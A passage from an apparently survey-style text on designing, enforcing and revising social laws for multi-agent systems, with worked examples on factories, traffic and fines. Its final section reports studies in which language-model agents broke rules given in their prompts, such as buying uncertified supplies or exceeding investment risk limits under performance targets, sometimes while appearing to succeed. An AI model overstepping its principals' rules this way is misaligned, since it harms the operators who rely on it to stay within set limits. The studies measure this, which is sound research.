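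The method also requires the designer to know the probabilities, the rewards and the default behaviour of every agent, and it assumes that all the agents obey the law. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, could help with larger problems, but it usually finds one good policy, and this method needs all the optimal ones. The only tests so far used small grids with two robots, so they don't show how well the method would work in a busy warehouse.

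The STRIPS method has a similar weakness, since its agents choose a plan in advance and never revise it except to wait. According to Fernandez and colleagues, Tuisov and Karpas extended the method in 2020 to agents that make a new plan when an action fails.

Nobody has yet built a program that finds robust laws for stochastic games. Fernandez and colleagues intend to search through sets of bans, as Nir and colleagues do, but expect the counterexamples to be less helpful. In STRIPS, a counterexample is one sequence of actions, so the program has few bans to consider. In a stochastic game, a counterexample is a policy covering every situation that chance might produce, so the program would have to consider banning even actions that the agents would rarely take.

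## Can laws be found or changed after the system has started?

To compute or verify a law in advance, a designer needs a model of the agents and their environment. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that designers often lack such a model for open systems, such as online marketplaces and supply chains, which agents join and leave freely. The designer also can't build a law into programs that belong to somebody else.

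A law can also stop working when the system changes. Suppose a fourth factory, d, opens on the river while law L1 is in force. L1 has no bans for d, so b, c and d can all lawfully dump on day 1 and kill the fish. The dynamic laws that logicians study would not help, because the designer plans every change to them in advance.

Morales therefore proposes a program that monitors the agents at run time and publishes norms for them. It needs no information about how the agents work and no help from them. According to Morales, earlier programs by Bou, Campos and their colleagues also worked at run time, but they adjusted an initial set of norms instead of creating new ones.

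### From a collision to a norm

The program repeats four steps:

1. It looks for conflicts, such as two cars in the same place. The designer has to specify what counts as a conflict.
2. If no existing norm applied to the agents in the conflict, it creates one. It picks one of these agents as responsible and works out what that agent perceived and did just before the conflict. The new norm forbids that action to every agent that perceives the same thing.
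3. It records what happens when agents obey the norm and when they break it.
4. It drops norms that perform badly. If the same conflict then happens again, it can try a different norm.

Suppose car a reaches a junction from the west and car b from the south. Both drive on and collide in the middle. Just before the collision, car a has empty road to its left and in front, and car b to its right. If the program picks car a, it creates the norm "do not go if the road to your left and in front is empty and a car is coming from your right". This is one case of the rule to give way to cars from the right. If the program picks car b, it creates a norm to give way to cars from the left.

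Either choice works in this case, but in others the program can pick the wrong car. For example, if a moving car hits one standing in a traffic jam, blaming the stationary car leads to a norm against standing still in a jam. The simplest version of the program picks at random when it has no relevant experience. It stores each conflict with the choice it made and updates that choice's score as the resulting norm succeeds or fails. When a similar collision happens, it blames the car in the position that worked best before.

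The method assumes that one of the agents in the conflict caused it by a visible action in the step just before. It would miss a driver who caused a crash between two other cars, or a mistake that led to a crash ten steps later.

Learning from conflicts also can't prevent a conflict the first time. If the government used it for the original three factories, the law wouldn't be useful until the fish had died once on each of the three days. If the program picked a factory at random each time and banned only that factory, it would end up with one of the 27 minimal laws, but probably not an even-handed one. The method therefore suits harms that a society can tolerate at least once, or that a designer can simulate.

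### Effectiveness and necessity

Morales evaluates norms by two ratios:

effectiveness = times agents obeyed without a conflict / times agents obeyed

necessity = times a conflict followed a violation / times agents broke the norm

For example, suppose cars obey a norm 90 times, with 9 collisions, and break it 10 times, with 8 collisions. Its effectiveness is 81/90 = 0.9 and its necessity is 8/10 = 0.8, so the norm is worth keeping. A norm requiring cars to stay stopped forever would be very effective but have low necessity, because cars could often drive on without hitting anything.

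If a norm fails the necessity test, the program's experience suggests that the ban is unnecessary. Unlike the test for unnecessary bans in a useful law, this test depends on how often violations cause harm. With the threshold of 0.2 that Morales uses in the traffic experiments, the program would eventually drop a norm if only one violation in ten led to a collision. This may be acceptable when the harm is minor, such as a scratched bumper, but not when it is a rare disaster.

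The test also depends on agents breaking the norm. If every agent obeys, there are no violations to count, so the program cannot discover that a norm is unnecessary. In the experiments, cars break norms at random, so the violations are a fair sample of what happens when a norm is broken. Real drivers might run a red light only when they can see that the road is empty. Their violations would look harmless, and the program might drop a norm that prevents many accidents.

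Effectiveness can also be misleading, because if an obedient car collides with one that broke a norm, the collision counts against the norm the obedient car followed. Morales expects occasional errors like this to matter little over many observations.

### BASE, IRON, SIMON and LION

Morales develops several strategies for running this process, each with an additional aim:

| Strategy | What it adds |
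|---|---|
| BASE | finds norms that prevent conflicts (effectiveness) |
| IRON | merges specific norms into general ones once it has evidence for each (compactness) |
| SIMON | also seeks compactness, but merges norms more optimistically and revises merges that went too far |
| LION | also looks for norms that can replace each other, so as to leave agents more freedom (liberality) |

A further strategy, DESMON, lets the designer set how much information the program needs before it puts a norm into force.

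BASE combines effectiveness and necessity into a single score, the share of all cases in which agents either obeyed the norm without a conflict or broke it and had a conflict. As a result, BASE can keep an unnecessary norm. If cars obey a norm 90 times and break it 10 times, and no collision ever follows, the score is 90/100 = 0.9. This is far above the threshold of 0.2, so BASE keeps the norm. IRON scores effectiveness and necessity separately, so it can drop the norm because its necessity is 0.

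IRON is also slower to react to bad luck. BASE drops a norm as soon as its score falls below the threshold, even if the score would soon recover. BASE then restores the norm after the next collision, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. IRON takes the average of a norm's last 100 values and adds and subtracts one standard deviation to get a range. It drops the norm only if the whole range is below the threshold. For example, if the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the range is 0.15 to 0.35 and the norm stays.

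IRON makes norms more compact by using a hierarchy of terms that the designer supplies. For example, it can merge norms to give way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines into "give way to emergency vehicles", but only if it has already created all three and all three perform well. The general norm therefore bans only what the specific norms already banned. If a specific norm later performs badly, IRON splits the general norm back into the specific ones and drops only the one that performs badly.

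### Experiments at a road junction

Morales tested BASE and IRON on a simulated junction on a 21-by-21 grid of cells. Three cars entered at every step, so traffic was heavy. Each car perceived only the three cells in front of it (left, centre and right) and could go or stop. All cars had the same fixed probability of breaking a norm that applied to them.

Both strategies started without any norms. A simulation counted as converged if it went 5,000 steps without a change to the norms or a collision that no norm covered. Morales gave BASE up to 10,000 steps to converge when he tested it alone, and gave both strategies up to 50,000 when he compared them.

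BASE could choose from 216 possible norms, which form more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets. IRON had 343 possible norms because it could also use the general term "anything". The table shows one typical run of each:

| | BASE | IRON |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of breaking a norm | 10% | 30% |
| First collision | step 12 | step 13 |
| Last change to the norms | step 309 | step 2,213 |
| Norms in the final set | 16 | 6 |
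| Conditions in those norms | 48 | 10 |

The 16 norms from BASE are variations on three rules: give way to the left, keep your distance, and give way to the right. IRON expresses much the same rules more briefly. For example, one of its norms requires a car to stop if a car on its left is heading right, whatever is in front of it or to its right.

Both final sets have the same redundancy as SIMON's rules, since they make cars give way to both sides. Scoring each norm separately is not enough to find such overlaps, so Morales developed LION.

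Whether IRON keeps a norm can depend on the necessity threshold. Its norm for keeping a distance from the car in front had an average necessity of only 0.33, because that car rarely stops suddenly. With a threshold of 0.5, IRON would probably have dropped this norm, although about a third of violations ended in a collision.

Morales then ran 100 simulations for each violation rate. At a violation rate of 10%, BASE always converged, and it found only seven different sets of norms, two of which made up 81% of the results. BASE did worse at rates above 20% and never converged above 30%. IRON always converged at rates up to 30% and converged in at least 78% of simulations between 40% and 60%, but it failed at 80%. In one simulation at 40%, BASE went through 251 sets of norms without settling on one, while IRON settled after 41.

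These results show that IRON can find stable norms even when many cars disobey, but they don't show that the junction becomes safe. Collisions caused by violations do not count against convergence, so cars may still crash after the norms have settled. The experiments use one small junction with identical cars, and the designer had to supply everything the program needs to recognise a collision, a car's view and its action.

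Morales also applied the method to an online community, where users' complaints about inappropriate content take the place of traffic collisions. The program creates a norm when enough users agree that it is needed.

### Changing as little as possible

A program that keeps changing the norms makes it hard for agents to plan, which is one reason Morales wants norms to be stable. When a change is unavoidable, the designer may want to make it as small as possible. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes and colleagues look for a law that achieves its objective at the least distance from the existing system. In their simplest measure, the distance is the number of arrows that the law deletes from the system's graph of states:

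distance = |R \ R′|

R is the set of arrows before the law and R′ is the set that remains.

An example of the problem is an administrator who lends a laptop to a director or to a group of teachers. The director can keep the laptop or return it. The objective is that whenever the director has the laptop, there is only one possible next holder. At least three laws achieve this, each by deleting a single arrow, so they all have a distance of 1, but their consequences differ greatly.

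Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also rank the features of the system that people want to keep. In the example, the most important feature (rank 3) is that the laptop can always get back to the administrator. The next is that the teachers can always get it (rank 2), and the least important is that the director can always get it (rank 1). The distance is the rank of the most important feature that the law removes, or 0 if it removes none.

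| Law | Arrows deleted | Distance by features |
|---|---|---|
| The director may not keep the laptop for another step | 1 | 0 |
| The administrator may not lend it to the director | 1 | 1 |
| The director may not return it | 1 | 3 |

The first law is clearly the best, but counting arrows does not show this. Counting arrows can also exaggerate a change. If it makes no difference which of three teachers has the laptop, banning loans to one of them has a distance of 1 even though nothing important changes.

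The ranking has a weakness too, because it ignores how many features a law destroys. A law that destroys only the most important feature counts as a larger change than one that destroys all the others. Finding the most conservative law is NP-hard under any of these measures, because finding any effective law is already NP-hard.

This approach can help a designer revise an old law by treating the system under that law as the existing system. But a law in this model can only delete arrows, so the designer can add bans but not lift them. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest studying changes that add arrows, which would let the designer relax a law that has become too strict.

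The fourth factory shows why the definition of a change matters. L1 bars one factory each day, but the river can absorb the waste of only two of the four, so the government must bar at least one more each day. It can choose among three factories each day, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to repair L1 with three new bans. In 17 of them, every factory can still dump on at least one day.

If the government counts new bans, all 27 solutions are equally conservative. If it counts only what changes for the existing factories, the most conservative one bars the new factory from dumping on any of the three days. As with minimal laws, the remedy is to state what every agent, including newcomers, is entitled to.

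### Conventions that nobody designs

Agents can also find a rule without a designer or a program that watches them. Morales describes a game that Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced in 1992, in which each agent starts with a red or a blue T-shirt at random. In every round, the agents meet in pairs, see each other's shirts, and decide what to wear next based on their memory of the agents they have met. After some rounds, everybody is expected to wear the same colour, although no agent sees the whole group.

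An agent can make this decision in many ways, such as copying the behaviour it has seen most often or learning from the payoffs it receives. Shoham and Tennenholtz used reinforcement learning, and Walker and Wooldridge later compared sixteen strategies.

Morales objects that this approach relies on agents that are able and willing to take part, which nobody can guarantee in an open system. In most versions, the agents also need to know the options beforehand, such as driving on the left or on the right, and cannot invent new ones.

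In the T-shirt game, any agreement is as good as any other, so a group that converges has succeeded. This is not true in general. Suppose two agents who meet both receive 2 if they use a new file format and 1 if they use an old one, while each receives −1 if their formats differ. If a share q of the group uses the old format, an agent can expect

- 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q from the new format
- q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from the old format.

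The old format is better for the agent if q is above 0.6. So if 70% of the group happen to start with the old format, the others have good reason to adopt it too, and everybody receives 1 instead of 2. An agent that copies the majority would adopt it even if only 51% used it. Once everybody uses the old format, nobody can gain by switching alone, because they would receive −1 instead of 1.

Agreement can even be what the designer wants to prevent. If each of the three factories dumps on the day it sees the others dump, they may all settle on the same day and kill the fish in every cycle.

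A designer can end a bad convention by banning it for everyone at once. If all the agents in the example must use the new format, each receives 2, and an agent that goes back to the old format alone receives −1. The ban is needed only to make them switch together, since afterwards no agent has a reason to go back.

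## How can self-interested agents be brought to obey?

The ban on the old file format is self-enforcing once everybody has switched, but many laws are not. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that an agent may do better by breaking a law that all the others obey.

Suppose two factories, A and B, share a lake, and each earns 10 before costs. A filter for a factory's waste costs 3, and each factory without one causes damage of 2 to itself and 2 to its neighbour. The table shows A's profit first.

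| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A does not filter | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

A law that requires both factories to filter raises each one's profit from 6 to 7. But each factory makes 1 more by not filtering, whatever its neighbour does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the first section.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein want rules to be stable, meaning no agent has an incentive to deviate. They consider this especially important in open systems, where newcomers bring new goals and strategies. If following the rules benefits each agent, the rules continue to hold even when the membership changes.

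### Laws that nobody gains by breaking

Tennenholtz gives a partial answer in his 1998 article. He assumes that agents are cautious and judge an action by the worst payoff it can bring if the other agent obeys the law. He defends this assumption with the example of software firms and robot operators whose contracts pay them for the tasks they can guarantee to complete.

For two agents and a payoff t that the designer wants to guarantee, a law is stable if three conditions hold for each agent, assuming that the other obeys:

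1. Some lawful action guarantees the agent at least t.
2. No forbidden action guarantees it more than its best lawful action does.
3. All its lawful actions guarantee it the same payoff.

Tennenholtz calls a law quasi-stable if it meets the first two conditions. He adds the third because an agent has no reason to use a lawful action that guarantees it less than another.

In his main example, two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D. The following payoffs fit his description, and they are the same for both agents:

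| Agent's own choice | Other invests in A | Other invests in B | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that whenever either agent invests in C or D, at least one of the two gets less than 1. The designer wants to guarantee each agent at least 1. A convention that requires both to invest in A fails, because an agent that knows the other will choose A can choose D and get 2. Every other convention fails too. But a law that only bans C and D is stable, because an agent that breaks it doesn't know whether the other will choose A or B and may end up with 0.

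The law works because it leaves the agents some freedom, which keeps them from predicting each other. Tennenholtz shows that it also works for agents that minimise their greatest possible regret. Such an agent prefers A or B, which give it at most 1 less than it could have had, to C or D, which may give it 2 less.

The law is less secure if agents care about their average payoff. Suppose an agent learns that the other invests in A 60% of the time. Option D then yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, so the agent gains by breaking the law. With these payoffs, the law deters such agents only if the other is equally likely to choose A or B. Tennenholtz could neither prove nor disprove that every stable law corresponds to an equilibrium in which agents choose at random among the lawful actions.

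Stable laws don't help the two factories. The only law that guarantees each of them a payoff of 7 requires both to filter, and a factory that breaks it is certain to get 8. So the objection still holds wherever breaking the law is profitable and carries no risk.

### When does a stable law exist?

Some games have no stable law, whatever payoff the designer aims for. Tennenholtz's example resembles matching pennies, except that all the payoffs are different. One agent wants to match the other's choice, and the other wants to differ. If the law fixes both agents' choices, one agent wants to switch. If it leaves an agent both options, one option guarantees that agent more than the other does, which violates the third condition.

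Finding a stable law is NP-complete, although finding a stable convention is easy. Tennenholtz's proof again uses the 3-SAT puzzle. Each clause has one tempting action, which benefits an agent unless the other agent might respond with an action that represents a solution of that clause. The law must therefore leave each agent one such response per clause, and these responses must not contradict each other, because contradictory responses lead to losses. Finding such a set of responses amounts to solving the puzzle.

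The search is quick if one agent has far fewer options than the other, at most on the order of log n when the other has n. If one agent has 10 options and the other has 1,024, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to restrict the agent with fewer options. For each of these, the designer keeps the other agent's best options and checks whether either agent would gain by deviating.

Tennenholtz also describes a type of game in which a stable law is easy to recognise. In this game, two agents who choose the same option both get 0, and whenever one agent wins, the other loses. A stable law that guarantees 0 exists if some option never loses. One also exists if the designer can divide the options into two groups so that no option beats another in its own group, in which case the law bans one group.

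In a version of rock, paper, scissors with four gestures arranged in a circle, each gesture beats the next and opposite gestures draw. The designer can forbid the second and fourth gestures. A player who breaks this law by using the second would beat the third but lose to the first. The ordinary game with three gestures can't be divided in this way, and it has no stable law that guarantees both players a payoff of 0.

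### Choosing a law that the tempted agent prefers

A designer who can choose between several effective laws can pick one that agents have reason to follow. In *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon return to the two trains at the tunnel. Without a law, two cautious trains that are both waiting will stay where they are, because neither can trust the other not to move. The deadlock ends only when one becomes reckless. A law that holds back the eastbound train favours the westbound one, but the eastbound train also benefits because it eventually gets through safely.

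They then replace the westbound train with a pedestrian, so that a collision would harm only one side. A prudent pedestrian would wait anyway, so a law that lets the train go first suits both. If the law made the train wait instead, selfish drivers would have no reason to obey it, and some pedestrians would never cross because they couldn't rely on drivers to stop.

But the law that agents follow most readily may not be the one the designer wants. For example, real pedestrian crossings give priority to the person in danger, which slightly inconveniences drivers. For norms that require agents to act against their own interests, Atkinson and Bench-Capon take three remedies from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The designer can make violations impossible, make them unattractive through sanctions, or rely on "honour", meaning that agents care enough about each other's interests.

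Honour would be enough to make the factories at the lake filter if they cared a little more about each other. Not filtering raises a factory's profit by 1 and lowers its neighbour's by 2, so a factory will filter if it gives its neighbour's profit more than half the weight of its own. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest building this concern for others into agents, much as parents instil it in children. But an owner who installs a considerate program earns 1 less than with a selfish one, whatever the neighbour does, so owners face the same dilemma when they choose programs.

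### A gate or a ticket inspector

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues' *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* compares regimentation and sanctions in a simulated railway station. Passengers should buy a ticket before entering the platform or boarding a train. Gates could stop everyone without a ticket, but checking passengers one by one would cause queues. The station can instead let people through and fine those it catches without a ticket, with a higher fine on the train than on the platform.

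Their programming language supports both methods. The designer writes rules that classify situations as violations and further rules that attach sanctions to violations. In the sample program, being on the platform without a ticket leads to a fine of 10 euros, while being on the train without one is a special violation that the system never allows. When a passenger tries to do something, the system

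1. works out what the station would look like afterwards,
2. checks this new situation for violations,
3. blocks the action if it finds the special violation, and
4. otherwise carries out the action and imposes any fines that apply.

A passenger without a ticket can enter the platform, but the system fines them 10 euros. Trying to board has no effect until they buy a ticket, after which they can board.

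Dastani and colleagues prefer sanctions where possible because regimentation greatly reduces the agents' autonomy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that people sometimes want an agent to break a rule. A driver may have to cross to the wrong side of the road to avoid an accident, or exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. A system that made such violations impossible would cause harm its designer never intended.

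A sanction can also be too crude. The sample program records the fine only as true or false, so an agent that has been fined once can keep entering the platform without a ticket at no further cost. A real system would have to count violations.

### How large does a fine have to be?

Dastani and colleagues assume that the system observes every action, so every violation leads to the sanction. Real inspectors miss some. Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a norm, p the probability that somebody detects the violation, and F the fine. The agent gains g − pF on average by breaking the norm. If it wants the highest average payoff, it will obey when

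pF > g.

At the lake, g is 1. If inspectors catch 20% of violations, a fine of 4 isn't enough, because it costs a violator only 0.8 on average. A fine of 6 costs 1.2 on average and changes the game as follows:

| | B filters | B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 7, 7 | 5, 6.8 |
| A does not filter | 6.8, 5 | 4.8, 4.8 |

Both factories now do better by filtering, whatever the other does. If both filter, nobody pays a fine.

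The condition also explains why the station might need a heavier fine on the train. Suppose a platform ticket costs 1 euro and a train ticket 6. Inspectors check a quarter of the people in each place, and anyone they catch pays the fine but may carry on. A 10-euro fine on the platform costs an offender 2.50 on average, which deters someone who is only seeing off a friend and would save 1 euro. A fare dodger risks being checked in both places. If the fine on the train is also 10 euros, the fare dodger pays 5 euros on average, which is less than the fare. Raising the train fine to 20 euros increases the average to 7.50, which makes buying a ticket cheaper.

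The condition depends only on the product pF, so a designer could raise the fine and inspect less. At the lake, a fine of 60 would deter violations even if inspectors caught only 2% of them. But an agent can't pay more than it has. If a factory has only 3 to lose, inspectors must catch more than a third of violations, however large the official fine is.

The condition also assumes that the agent knows p and F and judges its options by their average payoff. Tennenholtz's cautious agents look only at the worst case, so any fine above 1 deters them if they might get caught. An agent that doesn't know about the fine, or cannot reason about it, isn't deterred. Dastani and colleagues do not assume that their agents can reason about norms, so in their system a fine may punish agents without influencing their decisions. The next section covers how agents built on language models respond to norms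 and sanctions.

A designer may not want to deter every violation. Suppose a factory's filter breaks down and the price of an emergency replacement raises the factory's gain from not filtering to 5. The neighbour would lose only 2, so the two factories together are better off if the first one breaks the norm. If 20% of violations are detected, a fine of 10 costs a violator 2 on average, which equals the neighbour's loss. A factory will then break the norm only when it gains more than its neighbour loses. Such a fine suits damage that can be measured in money, but not an outcome that must never occur.

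### What if the monitor makes mistakes?

An imperfect monitor may also fine agents that obeyed. If this happens with probability q, obeying costs qF on average, and the condition becomes

(p − q)F > g.

Suppose inspectors catch 20% of the violators at the lake but also wrongly fine 10% of the factories that filter. To deter violations, the fine must then be above 10 instead of above 5. A fine of 11 is enough, but it costs each obedient factory 1.1 on average. This reduces its profit from 7 to 5.9, which is less than the 6 it would have made without any law. So the law keeps the lake clean but leaves both factories worse off, unless the government returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on whether they filter.

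If the monitor fines obedient factories as often as violators, no fine, however large, can deter violations, because obeying doesn't make a factory less likely to be fined.

The designer can pay for a better monitor or adopt a norm that the existing monitor can check. For example, if inspectors cannot tell at night whether a factory is filtering its water, the government can forbid any discharge at night. Inspectors can enforce this norm by looking at the outlet pipe, but the norm also bans harmless discharges of filtered water. An enforceable norm may therefore have to include bans that would be unnecessary if everybody obeyed.

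### Choosing norms and fines for a whole game

With the fine of 6, each factory prefers to filter no matter what the other does. In general, an agent's best choice depends on what the others do, so the designer has to predict the outcome of the whole game. Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, treat this as mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested players produce a desired result. They add norms and sanctions to a model of the agents' environment and ask whether these can enforce a given behaviour when agents follow their own preferences.

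For the lake, the designer would write down the factories' payoffs, subtract the expected fines, and find the equilibria of the resulting game, which are the joint outcomes where no factory gains by changing its behaviour alone. The norms and fines work if the factories filter in equilibrium. With two factories there are only four joint outcomes, so it is simple both to check given fines and to find fines that work. Bulling and Dastani's longer article, *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), reports that its decision problems have high complexity, but that this is in line with results for related problems. It also proposes a language in which designers can write such environments as executable programs.

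A game may have several equilibria, some of them bad, so the same norm and fine can produce either full obedience or none. Suppose the inspectors at the lake are so busy that when both factories break the norm, they catch each one only 10% of the time instead of 20%. With a fine of 6, it is still an equilibrium for both factories to filter, because a factory that stops alone gets 6.8 instead of 7. But it is now also an equilibrium for neither to filter, because each gets 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 and would get only 5 by filtering alone.

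Zlotkin and Rosenschein would accept a mechanism like this. They publish a recommended strategy with the rules and consider it enough that no agent gains by being the only one to depart from it. This is reasonable if the agents' designers read the recommendation and expect others to follow it. A government that takes over a lake where nobody filters can't assume they will, so it needs a fine above 10 to make filtering pay even for a factory whose neighbour doesn't filter.

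Promising payments may be a cheaper way to influence agents. *K-Implementation* (2011) considers a party that cannot change the rules of a game but can credibly promise payments. In one example, two agents each choose f or s, and the party wants the first to choose f and the second s. It promises the first agent 10 if both choose f and the second agent 10 if both choose s. The first agent's best choice is then f whatever the second does, and the second's best choice is s. The party pays nothing because the agents make different choices.

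The same idea removes the bad equilibrium at the lake. The government keeps the fine of 6 and promises 3 to any factory that was filtering when inspectors caught its neighbour not filtering. A factory that filters alone now gets 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 on average, more than the 5.4 it would get by not filtering. Filtering becomes the best choice whatever the other factory does, so both factories filter and the government pays nothing.

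A promise costs the government nothing here because both factories filtering was already an equilibrium. It was not an equilibrium in the original game without fines, so there the government would actually have to pay each factory more than 1 for filtering.

### Paying agents to accept a law

To set a fine or a payment, the designer has to know what a ban costs the agents, but the agents may lie about this. According to Wu and colleagues, Bulling and Dastani assume that all agents' preferences are public. Wu and colleagues' own method pays agents for accepting bans and gives them a reason to report their costs truthfully.

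Two agents write data to a shared storage and take turns controlling it. An agent can also write while the other is in control, which causes an error if both write at once. A ban costs agent 1 10 and agent 2 15. Wu and colleagues compare eight laws, including these three:

| Law | Value to the designer | Cost of bans | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Agents may not write while the other is in control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
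| The same, and the agent in control must write | 106 | 50 | 56 |

The second law is the best of the eight. It puts one ban on each agent.

Suppose the designer knows only that every cost from 0 to 20 is equally likely. As in the earlier factory example, the method doubles each reported cost when comparing laws. If both agents report truthfully, the second law scores 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, still the highest score.

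For each ban, the designer pays the agent the highest cost it could have reported without losing the ban, rather than the cost it did report. If agent 1 reported x, the second law would score 90 − 30 − 2x. This is above 32 if x is below 14, so agent 1 receives 14. By the same calculation, agent 2 receives 19.

If agent 1 claims a cost of 13, it still receives 14. If it claims 15, the designer imposes no bans, and agent 1 misses out on a profit of 4. Understating doesn't help either. An agent with a true cost of 17 could get the ban by reporting 10, but it would receive only 14 and lose 3.

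Wu and colleagues prove that this works in general for their model. An agent does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the others report, and a truthful agent doesn't lose by taking part. The mechanism also gives the designer the highest expected profit (the value of the law minus the payments) of any mechanism that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium and participation worthwhile. The proofs assume that the agents' costs are independent and that all of an agent's bans cost it the same. The last assumption is quite restrictive, since a ban on writing may cost an agent much more than a ban on routine work.

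The designer has to pay extra to make the agents truthful. In the storage example, it pays 14 + 19 = 33 for bans that cost the agents 25, so it keeps 57 instead of 65. This is still much more than the 32 it would have without a law.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as self-enforcing, but the payments only make agents willing to accept the bans. In the model, the law then removes the forbidden actions, so an agent cannot take the payment and write anyway. Without such regimentation, even an agent that had reported its costs truthfully would need monitoring. Agent 1, for example, could save its cost of 10 by ignoring the ban. If the designer withholds agent 1's payment of 14 when it detects a violation, agent 1 will obey only if the detection probability is above 10/14, or about 71%. For agent 2, the threshold is 15/19, or about 79%.

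### What each method requires

Regimentation works only where the designer controls the environment. An electronic auction can reject an unlawful bid, and AMELI, a platform for running such institutions, makes every violation of its norms impossible. A government can't do the same to factories that own their pipes. But where regimentation is possible, the designer doesn't need to know the agents' preferences or wealth, because an agent can't take the forbidden action however much it would gain.

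Sanctions require someone to detect violations and impose penalties. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that this adds another agent to the system, which might not do its job. If detection is doubtful, the other agents also become less sure that everyone will obey, and giving them that certainty was a main reason for the law. For example, a driver at a junction isn't much reassured by knowing that whoever hits them will probably be fined. Spare bans can help because they may prevent the harm even if one agent disobeys.

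A penalty must also reach the agent that deserves it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubt that honour offers much protection online, where agents can easily hide their identities. Fines have the same problem if an owner can delete a program that owes money and start a copy under another name. The designer can ask for a deposit before an agent joins, so that even an anonymous agent has something to lose. At the lake, with a detection rate of 20%, the deposit would have to exceed 5. A deposit also keeps out honest agents that cannot afford it.

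The methods have different weaknesses, so a designer can combine them. The station program, for example, fines passengers without tickets on the platform, where a missed violation does little damage, and puts the barrier at the train door.

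## Do laws hold for agents built on language models?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and tools for tasks such as placing orders or sending messages. They usually state the rules in ordinary language in the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds.

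In the earlier sections, a law was a set of banned actions that an obedient agent never took. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast classic agents, which follow explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with language-model agents, whose responses are probabilistic. They also point out that natural language is prone to ambiguity. A language-model agent has to interpret the law each time it acts, so researchers can measure how often it obeys but can't prove that it always will.

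An agent given a rule in its prompt can still take the forbidden action, and nothing happens to it if it does, so the rule is neither regimentation nor a sanction. A fine mentioned in the prompt is a sanction only if someone collects it.

### How often do agents obey a rule in the prompt?

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each model's prompt included an instruction to watch costs and mentioned an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000. The model had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. Under identical conditions, the most obedient model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least obedient 43.5%.

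The wording of the rule and the stated fine greatly affected how often the models chose a certified supplier. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | "Not mandatory", large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 72% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
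| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

These results do not fit the deterrence condition from the previous section, under which a self-interested agent obeys when the expected fine exceeds its gain from a violation. The gain here is $2,400, so with no fine the condition predicts that every model will buy the cheap toner, but nearly all of them obeyed. Adding a fine of $2,400 and an "unlikely" audit should make obedience slightly more attractive, but Gemini 3 Flash went from always obeying to obeying about a third of the time. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups made parents come late more often because they treated it as a price.

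The last column combines a "likely" audit with a fine of $7,200, so obeying is cheaper if the chance of an audit is above one third. Two of the four models still mostly chose uncertified suppliers. However, the prompt also allowed them to use any supplier, so strictly speaking they broke no rule.

Pressure from a manager or an employee also caused many violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning, so they rarely overlooked it.

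Agents also break rules when nobody asks them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic tasks, such as managing investments or setting wages. Depending on the model, 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions broke a rule. When the prompt gave only a performance target, without asking the model to break the rule, the rate was still 10.1% to 29.5%.

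In one group of tasks, the agent had to keep risky investments below a limit. All eight models refused when a user openly asked them to exceed it. But when they had a target for returns and no such request, two exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases. In longer tests, some agents that obeyed at first began to break rules as their targets rose.

Even the lowest of these rates is high for an agent that acts often. An agent that breaks a rule in 8.5% of its decisions has about a 7% chance of making 30 independent decisions without a violation. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so everyday rates may be lower. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that agents that succeed under pressure often comply much less with procedural rules, so a designer who looks only at results may miss the violations.

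### Do models recognise a violation?

Agents might break norms because they don't understand them. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five models about 30 short stories and 30 comic strips. The stories concerned five everyday norms, such as not littering and not jumping a queue. In some, a character obeyed the norm. In others, somebody broke it and bystanders did nothing, gave gentle advice or scolded the offender. The models had to name the norm and answer questions such as whether anyone had broken it.

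On average, the models correctly answered 95.33% of the questions about the written stories and 83.58% of those about the comics. They did worst on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. In these stories, somebody scolds both the offender and the bystanders who let the offence pass. Median accuracy on metanorms was 75%, and many models did not detect that the bystanders were being punished. This failure is easy to miss in an average, because a model that always answered that no bystanders were punished would be right about 25 of the 30 written stories.

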